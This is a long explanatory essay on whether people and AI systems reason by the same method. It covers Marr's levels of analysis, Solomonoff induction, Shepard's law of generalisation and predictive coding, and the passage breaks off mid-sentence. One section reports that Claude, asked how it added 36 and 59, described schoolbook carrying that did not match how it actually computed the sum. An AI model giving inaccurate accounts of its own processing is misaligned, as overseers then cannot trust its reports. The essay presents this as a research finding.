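# Do humans and AI systems share one way of learning from experience, and what can their behaviour tell us about how they work?

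## What would it mean for a person and an AI system to reason by the same method?

Induction means drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. A child who walks up to a dog because the last four were friendly is using induction, as is a doctor who reads a scan based on what she saw in earlier patients. AI systems do it too. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, starts with no knowledge of any language but, after training on trillions of words, can continue sentences that nobody has written before. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about how similar human and AI reasoning are. Some hold that any system able to learn about the world must use essentially the same algorithm (a step-by-step procedure for getting from an input to an output), so people and AI systems reason alike. Others reply that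 many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so similar behaviour reveals little about the mechanisms that produce it.

A good part of this disagreement turns on the word "same", which can mean at least five things here.

### Data and inductive bias

The sequence 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8, if the rule is to double each time, or with 7, if the rule is to add one, then two, then three. Both rules fit the three numbers equally well. A fourth number would eliminate at least one of them, but infinitely many other rules would still fit all four numbers. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. "Bias" is a neutral term here, since a learner without one would have no basis for guessing the next number.

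Linguists have argued about a famous case of this for decades. The "poverty of the stimulus" argument, which Millière and Buckner (2026) set out in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, is that the speech children hear is compatible with many grammars, yet children reliably settle on the right one, without explicit correction and without the errors that rival grammars would lead to. Followers of Noam Chomsky conclude that children have innate constraints specific to language. A more general bias might be enough, but it is hard to see how a child could learn the right grammar with no bias at all.

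Part of a learner's bias comes from the hypotheses it can represent. Imagine two programs that use the same procedure to adjust the numbers in a formula, little by little, until the formula fits the sequence 1, 2, 4. The program with a quadratic formula predicts that the next number is 7, while the one with an exponential formula predicts 8. A system's inductive architecture is everything that determines what it concludes from given data: the hypotheses it can represent, its inductive bias and its procedure for learning.

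### The learning rule and the learned algorithm

A system's learning rule is the procedure that changes it in response to data. For language models, the rule is a form of gradient descent. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable numerical weight. Training measures how far the network's output was from the target and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. In a language model's main phase of training, the output is a prediction of the next token, a word or piece of a word. When training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the procedure the network uses to turn inputs into outputs is its learned algorithm. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that people define the training objective explicitly, while the algorithms and representations emerge from training and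 are often opaque.

Confusing the two leads to a common mistake, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The argument is that because developers trained the model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does, so it cannot reason. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) answers by comparing the model's training to evolution. Natural selection shaped human beings for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem is not thinking about either. Alexander also likens the model's learning to the brain's. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself, and what this process builds need not look like prediction from the inside.

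Still, an algorithm can show traces of the objective that produced it. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because "30" appears more often in text. A procedure that simply counted would be about equally accurate in both cases.

A trained model can also perform induction itself, which complicates any comparison with people. Given 1, 2, 4 in a prompt, it will continue the sequence although none of its weights change, so its preference for 8 or 7 as the next number belongs to the learned algorithm and not to gradient descent. Ku and colleagues describe work that recovered such preferences from GPT-4's predictions, as implicit assumptions about how large or long-lasting things usually are. Researchers can then compare these with human assumptions. "The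 inductive bias of a language model" can therefore mean either the bias of its training or the bias of the trained system.

### Marr's three levels

The standard vocabulary for sorting such claims comes from David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines. His *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982) explains it with a cash register. The computational level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds because shopping follows the rules that define addition, whatever the machine is made of. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not affect the bill, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and a refund cancels a purchase.

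The algorithmic level concerns how the device gets from prices to total. This requires a way to write numbers and a series of steps for combining them, and the choice of one affects the choice of the other. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but hard to see whether it is a power of 2, while binary notation does the reverse. The implementation level concerns what physical parts carry out the steps. Marr remarks that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as a supermarket cash register, in very different hardware. He also mentions a working tic-tac-toe machine that two engineers built out of Tinkertoys.

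Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely and that each allows a wide choice. Ku and colleagues apply the levels to language models, with the training objective at the top, the learned representations and processes in the middle, and artificial neurons and their connections at the bottom. They concede that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels.

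The scheme doesn't depend on having exactly three levels. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, used four, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, splits the physical level into three. Separating the levels is useful because it keeps people from arguing when they are talking about different levels. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion over whether different networks learn the same thing to comparisons that mix levels.

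### Two imaginary adders and five senses of "same"

Suppose that two devices each receive 36 + 59 and output 95.

The column adder uses the method taught in school. It adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9.

The estimating adder has two parts that work at the same time. One produces a rough total, say 93, that is never more than four away from the correct sum. The other works out the last digit exactly, in this case 5. The only number within four of 93 that ends in 5 is 95, so the adder outputs 95.

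As long as the estimate stays within four, the two adders give the same output for all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so they are behaviourally equivalent over those inputs. They are not strongly equivalent, because that would also require them to use the same algorithm. The table lists the five senses of "same" and shows how the adders compare on each.

| Sense of "same" | What has to match | The two adders |
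|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The output for every input considered | Match on two-digit sums |
| Inductive bias | The generalisation preferred when the data leave several open | Unknown: it depends on how each came to add |
| Learning rule | The procedure that changes the system in response to data | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Learned algorithm | The steps from input to output | Differ |
| Representations | The patterns of internal activity that encode an input | Overlap: both encode a last digit, only one encodes a rough total |

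Two systems can easily share a method in one of these senses but not in another. The quadratic and exponential programs had the same learning rule but different biases. A program that tried a list of rules in order and stopped at the first one that fitted would agree with the exponential program about 1, 2, 4 if doubling came first on its list, even though it makes no gradual adjustments. Gradient descent can train one network to add and another to play chess, so the two networks share a learning rule but presumably have very little of their algorithms in common.

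Algorithm and representation can also vary independently. A device could add column by column, with carrying, in binary. It would follow the same general recipe as the column adder, but on the strings 100100 and 111011, and it would carry in a different place. Whether that counts as the same algorithm depends on how finely one describes the steps, a problem that remains in real networks. Another device could use ordinary decimal digits but add by counting up from 36 fifty-nine times. Real systems can encode numbers in stranger ways than either. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models lay numbers out along a kind of helix.

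### Underdetermination and identifiability

An observer who sees only "36 + 59" go in and "95" come out cannot tell which adder is in the box. This is underdetermination, which means that the available evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations. The 1, 2, 4 puzzle has the same problem, but here the data are the device's answers and the competing rules are mechanisms. The observer is doing induction about the device and brings a bias to it. Someone who learned to carry at school will probably assume that the device carries.

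Two explanations can differ without being incompatible. "The device adds" and "the device carries" are both true of the column adder, at different levels. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) count two explanations as conflicting only if they are meant to explain the same behaviour and simplify the system in the same way, yet describe different computations or place the same computation in different parts of the network.

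The opposite of this situation is identifiability, a term Méloux and colleagues borrow from statistics. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions together allow only one set of values for its parameters. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. The explanation of the box is not identifiable under the standard "reproduces every two-digit sum", because carrying and estimating both meet it.

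Errors across many sums can reveal a difference in method that a single answer does not. Suppose each adder occasionally makes a mistake. The column adder forgets its carry and outputs 85. The estimating adder's rough total is too low, at 88, so it also outputs 85, the nearest number ending in 5. Both methods can produce the same wrong answer, just as both can produce the right one. But 32 + 51 has no carry to forget, while a bad estimate can still make the answer wrong. Over many sums, the column adder's errors would cluster in those that require carrying, and the estimating adder's would not.

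Marr relied on this kind of evidence. He wrote that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways at the limits of their performance. Experiments on human perception persuaded him and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for depth vision, but they kept their theory of what the brain was computing. Language models can be tested in a similar way. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes a shortcut for estimating carries that works reasonably well when a model adds two numbers and deteriorates when it adds several. Such testing may be limited in principle, since there are theorems about machines that no test of inputs and outputs can tell apart.

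### Explaining from outside and from inside

So far we have studied the adders only from outside, using their inputs, their outputs and whatever they state about themselves. Psychologists have mostly had to study people this way, using error patterns and reaction times. Outsiders often have to study leading AI models this way too, because companies do not release the weights of many of them, as Ku and colleagues note.

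A system's statements about itself should be considered separately from the rest of its behaviour. The estimating adder is a simplified version of a case reported in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the company's model Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately. If so, Claude's explanation is better evidence of what was in its training text than of how it did the sum.

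Explaining a system from inside means working from its internal states, which a researcher can read or change. Reading them gives weaker evidence of how the system works. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare it to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use it. Changing a state shows whether the system depends on it. If the carry is held at zero in the column adder, 36 + 59 gives 85, while the estimating adder has no carry to hold. For large models, this work is still at an early stage. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that existing methods give only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the high-level abilities that people argue about.

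### The two positions

The case for a shared method starts from the fact that people and machines both have to anticipate what comes next from limited experience. Only a learner whose bias suits the world's regularities will do well across many tasks, so learners that succeed broadly have little room to differ. Alexander adds that repeated prediction and correction shaped both brains and language models, and produced in each a model of the world resting on low-level machinery that is about equally bizarre in both. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the brain's learning is also a kind of optimisation, so a similar enough training environment should push artificial networks towards brain-like solutions. Language models have a further advantage in reaching such solutions, because people wrote much of their training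 text. Alexander allows for some differences of algorithm, but the strongest version of the position holds that there is fundamentally one way to learn from experience and that any system that learns well is using it.

People who argue for many mechanisms accept that AI systems succeed at these tasks but deny that success reveals the method. Millière and Buckner give the example of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In one study GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did about as well as nine-year-olds on classic tests of it. In another, small changes to the tests made performance much worse, even though the required inference stayed the same. A child may pass by reasoning about beliefs and a model by exploiting patterns in text, and both could get the same score. The argument also applies to people. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025)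 argues that human behaviour which fits a system of symbolic rules could come from mechanisms more like neural networks that closely approximate those rules. On the strongest version of this position, a task determines at most what a successful system computes, not how, and even extensive similarity in behaviour is by itself no reason to infer a shared method.

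## Does the mathematics of ideal induction single out one algorithm?

The claim that there is fundamentally one way to learn from experience has its best theoretical support in the work of Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical study of complexity. In 1964 he described a way of predicting that would eventually pick up any pattern a computer program can produce. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, a paper from Google DeepMind, go so far as to write that it arguably solved the problem of induction. If Solomonoff found the best way to learn, then perhaps everything that learns well is doing some version of it. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

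1. There is an optimal way to learn from data.
2. A learner that succeeds on many kinds of data must approximate the optimal way.
3. Learners that approximate the same thing work alike.

It would follow that people and AI systems, insofar as they learn well, work alike.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff imagined a sequence of 0s and 1s that arrives one symbol at a time. The task is to give a probability for each possible next symbol. The 0s and 1s can encode text, pictures and measurements, so the task covers many kinds of data.

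To make a prediction, take a general-purpose programming language and consider every program whose output begins with the symbols seen so far. Give each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight. (This is also the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit.) The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next. In symbols, with ℓ(p) for the length of program p:

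M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x)

Some programs print nothing further, so the shares for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one.

Suppose that in some language, the shortest program that produces 1, 2, 4 by doubling is 10 bits long, and the shortest that produces it by adding one, then two, then three is 12 bits long. If no other program fitted, the odds would be four to one in favour of 8 over 7 as the next number. The method is therefore a precise version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, except that the more complicated explanation keeps some weight as long as it fits.

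This predictor can be called optimal because its total loss is limited. The loss on each prediction, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that arrived. A probability of one-half gives a loss of 1 bit, one-quarter gives 2, and one in a million gives about 20. If the data come from a program N bits long, that program always fits, so its weight is always part of the sum, and the total loss can never exceed N bits, however long the sequence. Each time the predictor gives the true symbol a probability of one-half or less, it loses at least 1 bit, so this can happen at most N times. Grau-Moya and colleagues give the example of a program that generates an endless film. Solomonoff's predictor would make a limited number of errors, though the bound doesn't determine when, and then get every remaining bit of the film right.

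A similar result covers random sources, such as a biased coin. If we square the gap between the predicted probability and the true one at every step and add up the squares for ever, the total is on average at most about 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the source. The total can stay below this limit only if the gaps shrink towards zero.

This guarantee depends little on program length. In the March preprint *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) derives the same kind of bound for any Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis on a list and reweights the hypotheses as data arrive. The learner's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis on the list by at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's prior. A prior of 2⁻²⁵ therefore allows up to 25 bits of extra loss, whether the prior is low because the hypothesis is complicated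 or for some other reason. Solomonoff's predictor can learn any computable pattern because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight. Sterkenburg doubts that its preference for simplicity adds anything to this ability.

### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A task that takes one short command in one language may take a page in another, so each general-purpose language gives a different version of Solomonoff's predictor.

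The standard answer is the invariance theorem. According to this theorem, switching from one general-purpose language to another lengthens the shortest program for any data by at most a fixed constant. The constant is roughly the length of an interpreter, a program in the new language that runs programs written in the old one. The same interpreter works for all data, so the constant doesn't grow with the amount of data. But it depends on the two languages, and even a small constant can make an enormous difference to a prediction.

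Two Bayesian learners, A and B, have both seen twenty 1s and consider only two hypotheses, "always 1" and "twenty 1s, then 0s". In A's language the first takes 5 bits to write and the second takes 25, so A gives them prior weights of 2⁻⁵ and 2⁻²⁵. In B's language the lengths are the other way round, and so are the weights. Both hypotheses fit all twenty symbols perfectly, so for each learner the ratio between the weights stays at 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1, in favour of its shorter hypothesis. Both learners have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but A is almost certain that the next symbol is a 1 and B is equally certain that it is a 0.

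If a 1 arrives, B loses about 20 bits, because it gave that symbol a probability of about one in a million. "Twenty 1s, then 0s" no longer fits the data, and B's predictions match A's from then on. If a 0 arrives, A incurs the loss instead, and its predictions come to match B's. Either way, the loss stays within the 25 bits that a prior of 2⁻²⁵ allows.

The fact that a single symbol ended an extreme disagreement offers limited reassurance. Sterkenburg confirms that, for two fixed languages, the length of the shortest program per symbol of data converges as the sequence grows. But if the languages are chosen after the data, the difference between them can be as large as one likes. If the 25 bits were 2,500, B's confidence would be absurd and the theorem would still hold. Real learners, like the child working out a grammar, always have finite data, so the choice of language can matter this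 much for them.

### No computer can run it

No algorithm computes Solomonoff's predictor, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to find it in a brain or a network. Computing it would require knowing which programs eventually print the observed sequence. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all.

A cleverer definition would not help, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963. Sterkenburg gives a short version of Putnam's proof. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence one symbol at a time, always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor, given the symbols so far, assigns a probability of one-half or less. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and applying this rule, yet the predictor never does better than chance on it. Any predictor that a computer can run will therefore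 fail to learn some pattern that a program can produce.

Defenders reply that although nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictor, one can approximate it, for instance by ignoring programs above a certain length and stopping each of the others after a certain number of steps. The result approaches the predictor as these limits rise. Defenders also have an answer to the complaint that the choice of language is arbitrary, which is that the different versions of the predictor converge as data accumulate. Neth's dilemma, which Sterkenburg recounts, is that they cannot give both answers, because the approximations need not converge with one another.

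A third learner, C, shows how this can happen. C considers "n 1s, then 0s" for every number n, giving each hypothesis a tenth of the weight of the one before, but it gives no weight to "always 1". After twenty 1s, C puts the probability of a 0 at 90%. When another 1 arrives, C discards one hypothesis and puts the probability of a 0 at 90% again. It will still do this after two million 1s, losing about 3.3 bits with each 1, while A loses practically nothing. C can never recover as B did, because B's prior, though terrible, gave the truth a probability above zero.

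C is easy to program, and in a sense it approximates Solomonoff's predictor. Sterkenburg points out that for any computable method, one can choose a language and a set of limits that make it count as an approximation. So successful learners may approximate the ideal, but only in a sense in which unsuccessful learners do too. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) give opposite answers to whether language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor. If Sterkenburg is right, neither answer means much unless it specifies a language and how close the approximation must be.

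### No free lunch, unless the world is simple

Putnam's sequence defeats one predictor at a time, but the no-free-lunch results apply to every learning method. They show that any method needs assumptions that help it on some data and hurt it on others. In a simple case, a learner has seen twenty 1s and must guess the next three symbols, which can take eight forms, from 000 to 111. If it always guesses 1, it gets all three right when they are 111 and all three wrong when they are 000. Over the eight forms it gets 12 of 24 guesses right, and so does every other rule for guessing. Sterkenburg adds that the exact results depend on how one defines the learning problem and success at it, and that some weak definitions allow a free lunch.

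The obvious weakness in this argument is that it counts all eight continuations equally. Nearly all long sequences of coin tosses have no pattern worth learning, but real-world data do seem to have such patterns. Goldblum and colleagues (2024) and Wilson (2025), both of whom Sterkenburg cites, similarly reply that real-world data tend to have simple patterns. A learner biased towards simple patterns does badly on data it will hardly ever meet, so the bias does it little harm.

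This reply gives the shared-method side a better argument than approximation to an ideal. If a particular bias helps learners succeed in the world, successful learners should tend to share it, however they acquired it. There is some evidence that neural networks have a suitable bias. Sterkenburg describes work by Mingard and colleagues (2025) on small networks that compute yes-or-no functions of yes-or-no inputs. The team set the weights at random, without training, and looked at which function each network computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. A function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity, as measured by a method related to ZIP compression, and how the team drew the random weights made little difference.

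Sterkenburg finds this interesting but objects to treating it as a version of Solomonoff's prior. Every probability distribution corresponds to some way of compressing data, so every learner prefers what is simple by some measure. Learner B, for example, prefers the hypothesis that is shortest in its own language. The experiment shows that certain networks prefer functions that a certain kind of compression handles well. This is an inductive bias like any other, and researchers still have to ask on which data it works and on which it fails. This objection seems right, but it does little to weaken the argument about people and machines, because a shared bias would be enough for that argument even if it were not universal. A more serious gap is that the experiment did not test people.

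In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an online discussion between Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, Lucius suggests that simple functions correspond to exponentially more settings of a network's weights than complicated functions do, and that fitting a large network to data is therefore an approximation of Solomonoff induction that takes very little computation. Dmitry objects that gradient descent moves in small steps rather than picking settings at random, and that some simple solutions can't be reached through a series of small improvements. His example is parity, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of certain inputs are "yes", and the learner must find out which inputs count. The rule is short, and a little algebra finds it, but networks struggle to learn it. If a network does solve such a problem, it probably takes a more roundabout route and ends up with a different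 solution from the one that a pure preference for simplicity would select. Lucius agrees, and calls his account a toy story.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. They designed a tiny programming language with seven instructions, generated random programs in it and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. They then trained networks of five designs, each in three sizes, to predict every next symbol in the programs' outputs, which were up to 256 symbols long. In theory, this training converges to a version of Solomonoff's predictor if the data are unlimited and the network can both represent the solution and find it. The team calls the assumptions about the network unrealistic.

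In practice, larger networks predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. All the networks beat a baseline that the team calculated from the program behind each sequence. That is impressive, because the networks never saw the programs. But the baseline is only a loose upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor, which nobody can calculate. The team also tested the trained networks on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers, the design behind most language models, benefited most from the earlier training, but even their accuracy improved only a little. The team acknowledges that its programming language does not necessarily give much weight to the tasks that people care about. Language models have an advantage here, because they learn from text that people wrote. The team also suggests that language models' ability to generalise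 from examples in a prompt could be seen as a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction.

A side experiment is more informative about whether learners with the same target work alike. The team trained networks on sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, a source simple enough for a computer to calculate the best possible predictions. On sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training, the largest Transformer matched those predictions, and the largest LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, came very close. The team takes the Transformer's match as a sign that it was averaging over hypotheses as the ideal predictor does. But on sequences of 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs still did well and the Transformers did not. The two networks therefore worked differently enough inside to affect their performance on longer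 sequences, even though both had approximated the same ideal very closely at the training length.

### Is intelligence more than induction?

Kaarel objects to the whole approach for a different reason. He argues that people invent mathematical concepts by thinking about which concept they need, not by gradually adjusting old ones until they fit. He considers language, logic, tool-making and working out how to think more central to intelligence than anything like gradient descent, and he doubts that thinking has a final formula any more than mathematics does. Lucius replies that a mind could learn such abilities by ordinary fitting. It might memorise which way of thinking worked last time, find a more general rule behind several such memories, and eventually arrive at something as sophisticated as formal logic.

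An essay in the journal Glass Bead makes a related objection to equating general intelligence with prediction. It argues that a mind also needs deduction and abduction (reasoning from evidence to an explanation), and that simplicity is a practical tool whose use depends on context. It also accuses Solomonoff's defenders of circular reasoning, because they assume that a computable process generates the data and then prove that their predictor is reliable on such data.

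The charge of circularity counts against the claim that Solomonoff justified induction without any assumptions, but not against the more modest claim that the predictor will learn the source if the source is computable. If intelligence involves more than induction, the argument for a shared method covers only part of intelligence. Even a proof that all good learners generalise in the same way would not show whether they invent concepts or choose problems in the same way.

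### Shepard's law as a more modest claim

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law of generalisation that requires much less of learners. It describes how far they extend what they know about one thing to another. Suppose a bird falls ill after eating a berry and must decide whether to eat a slightly larger one. According to Shepard's law, the tendency to generalise falls with the distance between the two items, steeply at first and then more gently. The curve is usually exponential, so each equal step in distance reduces generalisation by the same proportion. The distance is psychological rather than physical. Researchers infer it from behaviour by placing items on a map so that the ones people find similar lie close together.

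Shepard derived the curve from the problem the learner faces. As *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) summarises it, he assumed a "consequential region" of unknown size, which in this example is the range of berry sizes that cause illness. Suppose the bird gives equal probability to ranges 2, 4, 6 and 8 millimetres wide, and the first berry could lie anywhere within the range. The probability that a berry 2 millimetres larger is also harmful is then 0.48. At 4 millimetres it is 0.21, and at 6 it is 0.06. The drop is largest close to the original berry, because every range that reaches a distant berry also reaches the nearer ones, while some ranges reach only the nearer ones. Shepard found that many other assumptions about the regions also lead to a roughly exponential curve.

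Shepard's evidence included shapes, colours, speech sounds and Morse code signals, and the colour data came from pigeons as well as people. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* points out that the law is at its core about how often people or animals confuse two stimuli, a simpler question than how they should reason from past cases to future ones. Shepard's original account also isn't enough to explain learning from several examples. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) tested one addition, the principle that hypotheses covering fewer objects should count for more, and found support for it across a range of datasets.

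Most tests of the law used small sets of simple stimuli. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, used photographs instead, 120 each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They took 214,200 existing judgements of similarity and collected 390,819 new judgements of generalisation from 2,406 people in the United States. The new participants saw two pictures and rated how likely the second animal, fruit or vegetable was to have a made-up enzyme, given that the first had it. An exponential curve fitted the data very well, with an average correlation of 0.96 after correction for noise in the ratings. But the exponential curve overlapped substantially with a quadratic curve and with a more flexible one, so the results are better evidence for a curve that flattens out than for the exact formula.

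The evidence from artificial networks is weaker. Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on 3,019 pictures of animals, many of them camouflaged. They tested whether the network's response for a category weakened with distance from the category's centre. When they used the average position of the pictures as the centre, some responses weakened with distance and others grew stronger. They then searched for a centre from which the responses only weakened, and found one for each category. Because they searched for exactly this pattern, finding it is weak evidence that the network follows Shepard's law. A response can also weaken with distance without declining exponentially, as the law requires.

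Even if networks matched Shepard's curve perfectly, this would not show that they generalise by the same steps as people and pigeons. Shepard derived the curve from what a sensible learner doesn't know about the world, and any mechanism that handles this uncertainty well should produce a similar one. A pigeon's brain presumably does so without averaging over every possible region.

### Where the argument fails

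The claim that there is an optimal way to learn is the strongest of the three premises. Bayesian learning comes with a mathematical guarantee once someone has fixed the hypotheses and their priors. But Solomonoff's predictor has infinitely many versions, depending on the programming language used to define it, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one language to another.

The argument fails at the claim that successful learners must approximate the ideal. If any computable method counts as an approximation, C counts even though it never learns that the 1s continue. If an approximation must instead learn every computable pattern, no brain or computer can do so, and none needs to in order to do well on the data it actually gets.

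Even if a learner matched Solomonoff's predictor over some range of data, we would still not know which algorithm it used. The predictor belongs to Marr's computational level because it specifies a probability for each sequence but not the steps for computing it. Sterkenburg presents a theorem that the same family of predictors can be defined in two ways, by running random input through a universal machine or by averaging over an infinite list of hypotheses. No program computes these predictors, so there is no ideal algorithm for learners to share. The guarantees also do not establish whether two systems have the same learning rule, which is the subject of theories like predictive coding, or whether they represent the world in the same way, which is the subject of separate theorems.

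The mathematics still supports a claim about predictions. Two Bayesian learners that both give some weight to the truth will eventually make much the same predictions, however different their priors, and a world with simple regularities will favour learners whose biases suit those regularities. So if a person and a model agree after seeing plenty of data, that is weak evidence that they share a bias. Comparing them after little data is more informative. For example, A and B make different predictions after twenty 1s, but the same prediction once the twenty-first symbol turns out to be a 1.

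## Do brains and neural networks learn by the same rule?

The mathematics of ideal induction does not specify how a learner should change in response to data. According to the biological version of the one-algorithm argument, brains and neural networks do this in the same way. The argument starts with the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which handles much of perception, language and planning. If a single learning rule trains the whole cortex, that rule must work for vision, hearing and language. If it also resembles the rule that trains language models, then people and AI systems learn in similar ways despite their different hardware.

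### One circuit across the cortex

In *An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function* (1978), the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle made the classic case that the cortex repeats one basic circuit many times and that each copy does the same kind of processing. If so, the visual cortex is visual only because its input comes from the eyes. Most of the cortex has six layers, with similar types of cell in similar arrangements, whether the area deals with touch, sight or speech. In the 1950s Mountcastle had also found that cells stacked in a narrow vertical column of a cat's touch cortex tend to respond to the same kind of stimulus.

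The cortex is only approximately uniform. The motor cortex has very little of the layer that receives most of the sensory input in other areas, and the primary visual cortex of monkeys and humans has a much higher density of neurons than other areas. Horton and Adams (2005), in *The Cortical Column*, argue that nobody has found a circuit that repeats across the cortex, and that some kinds of column are present in one animal and absent in another of the same species. Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, we still wouldn't know its learning rule, because a wiring diagram shows which cells connect but not how the connections change.

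### Vision in the auditory cortex

If Mountcastle was right, auditory cortex that receives signals from the eyes should learn to process them. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues tested this in ferrets, whose visual pathways are still growing at birth. Signals from the eyes and ears both pass through the thalamus, deep in the brain, on their way to the cortex. In newborn ferrets, the team destroyed some of the usual targets of the fibres from the eyes and cut off the auditory part of the thalamus from its normal input. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which sent visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

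Sur, Garraghty and Roe reported in 1988 that cells in the auditory cortex of these animals responded to light. Some responded most strongly to edges at a particular angle or movement in a particular direction, as many cells in the visual cortex do. In *Induction of Visual Orientation Modules in Auditory Cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found that cells that responded most strongly to similar angles sat close together, in a map like the visual cortex's but less orderly.

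The ferrets could also use these signals. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) rerouted visual input in only one half of the brain. They trained the animals to go to one side for a reward after a light and to the other side after a sound, showing the light only to the normal half. When they later showed a light to the rerouted half, the ferrets mostly went to the side they had learned for lights. They stopped doing so after the team removed the auditory cortex in that half. Vision through the rerouted pathway was less sharp than normal.

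These experiments show that auditory cortex can learn to handle visual input, at least in a newborn and at an early stage of processing. They don't identify the learning rule, because many rules produce units that detect edges. In 1996, Olshausen and Field got such units from a program that learned to describe photographs with as few active units as possible. Image-recognition networks trained by gradient descent also develop them.

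### Predictive coding and backpropagation

Predictive coding is a more specific proposal about what the repeated circuit does. In the model of visual cortex that Rao and Ballard published in 1999, learning has four steps:

1. **Predict.** Each level of the visual system sends the level below a prediction of that level's activity.
2. **Compare.** The lower level subtracts the prediction from its actual activity.
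3. **Pass on the error.** The difference goes back up, and the higher level revises its activity until the errors are as small as it can make them.
4. **Adjust.** Each connection changes slightly, in proportion to the remaining error and to the activity of the cell that made the prediction.

Someone who takes a dark shape on the sofa for a cushion expects it to stay still. If it moves, the error first changes the person's interpretation from cushion to cat. It then slightly changes the connections between neurons, so that the person more readily sees a similar shape as a cat next time.

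A language model in training also predicts, compares and adjusts. It gives a probability to every possible next token, and the error depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Backpropagation then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. The moving cushion makes a person reinterpret the shape, but the language model's error changes only its weights and doesn't make it reinterpret the sentence it has just read. The predictions also differ. A language model predicts the next token, while Rao and Ballard's model predicts the present image from a higher-level description of it, although other versions of the theory predict the next moment.

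Next-token prediction is a task, whereas backpropagation is a rule for working out which weights to change. A brain could share the task without sharing the rule, so the rules need to be compared separately.

*An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2017) describes how a predictive coding network can approximate backpropagation. A chain of three units shows how backpropagation works. The input is 1, the first connection multiplies it by 1 and the second by 2, so the output is 2. The target is 2.5, so the error is 0.5. Backpropagation leaves the middle unit at 1. The change to the second weight is proportional to the error times the middle unit's activity, or 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The change to the first weight is proportional to the error times the second weight times the input, or 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1. The first weight therefore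 changes twice as much as the second.

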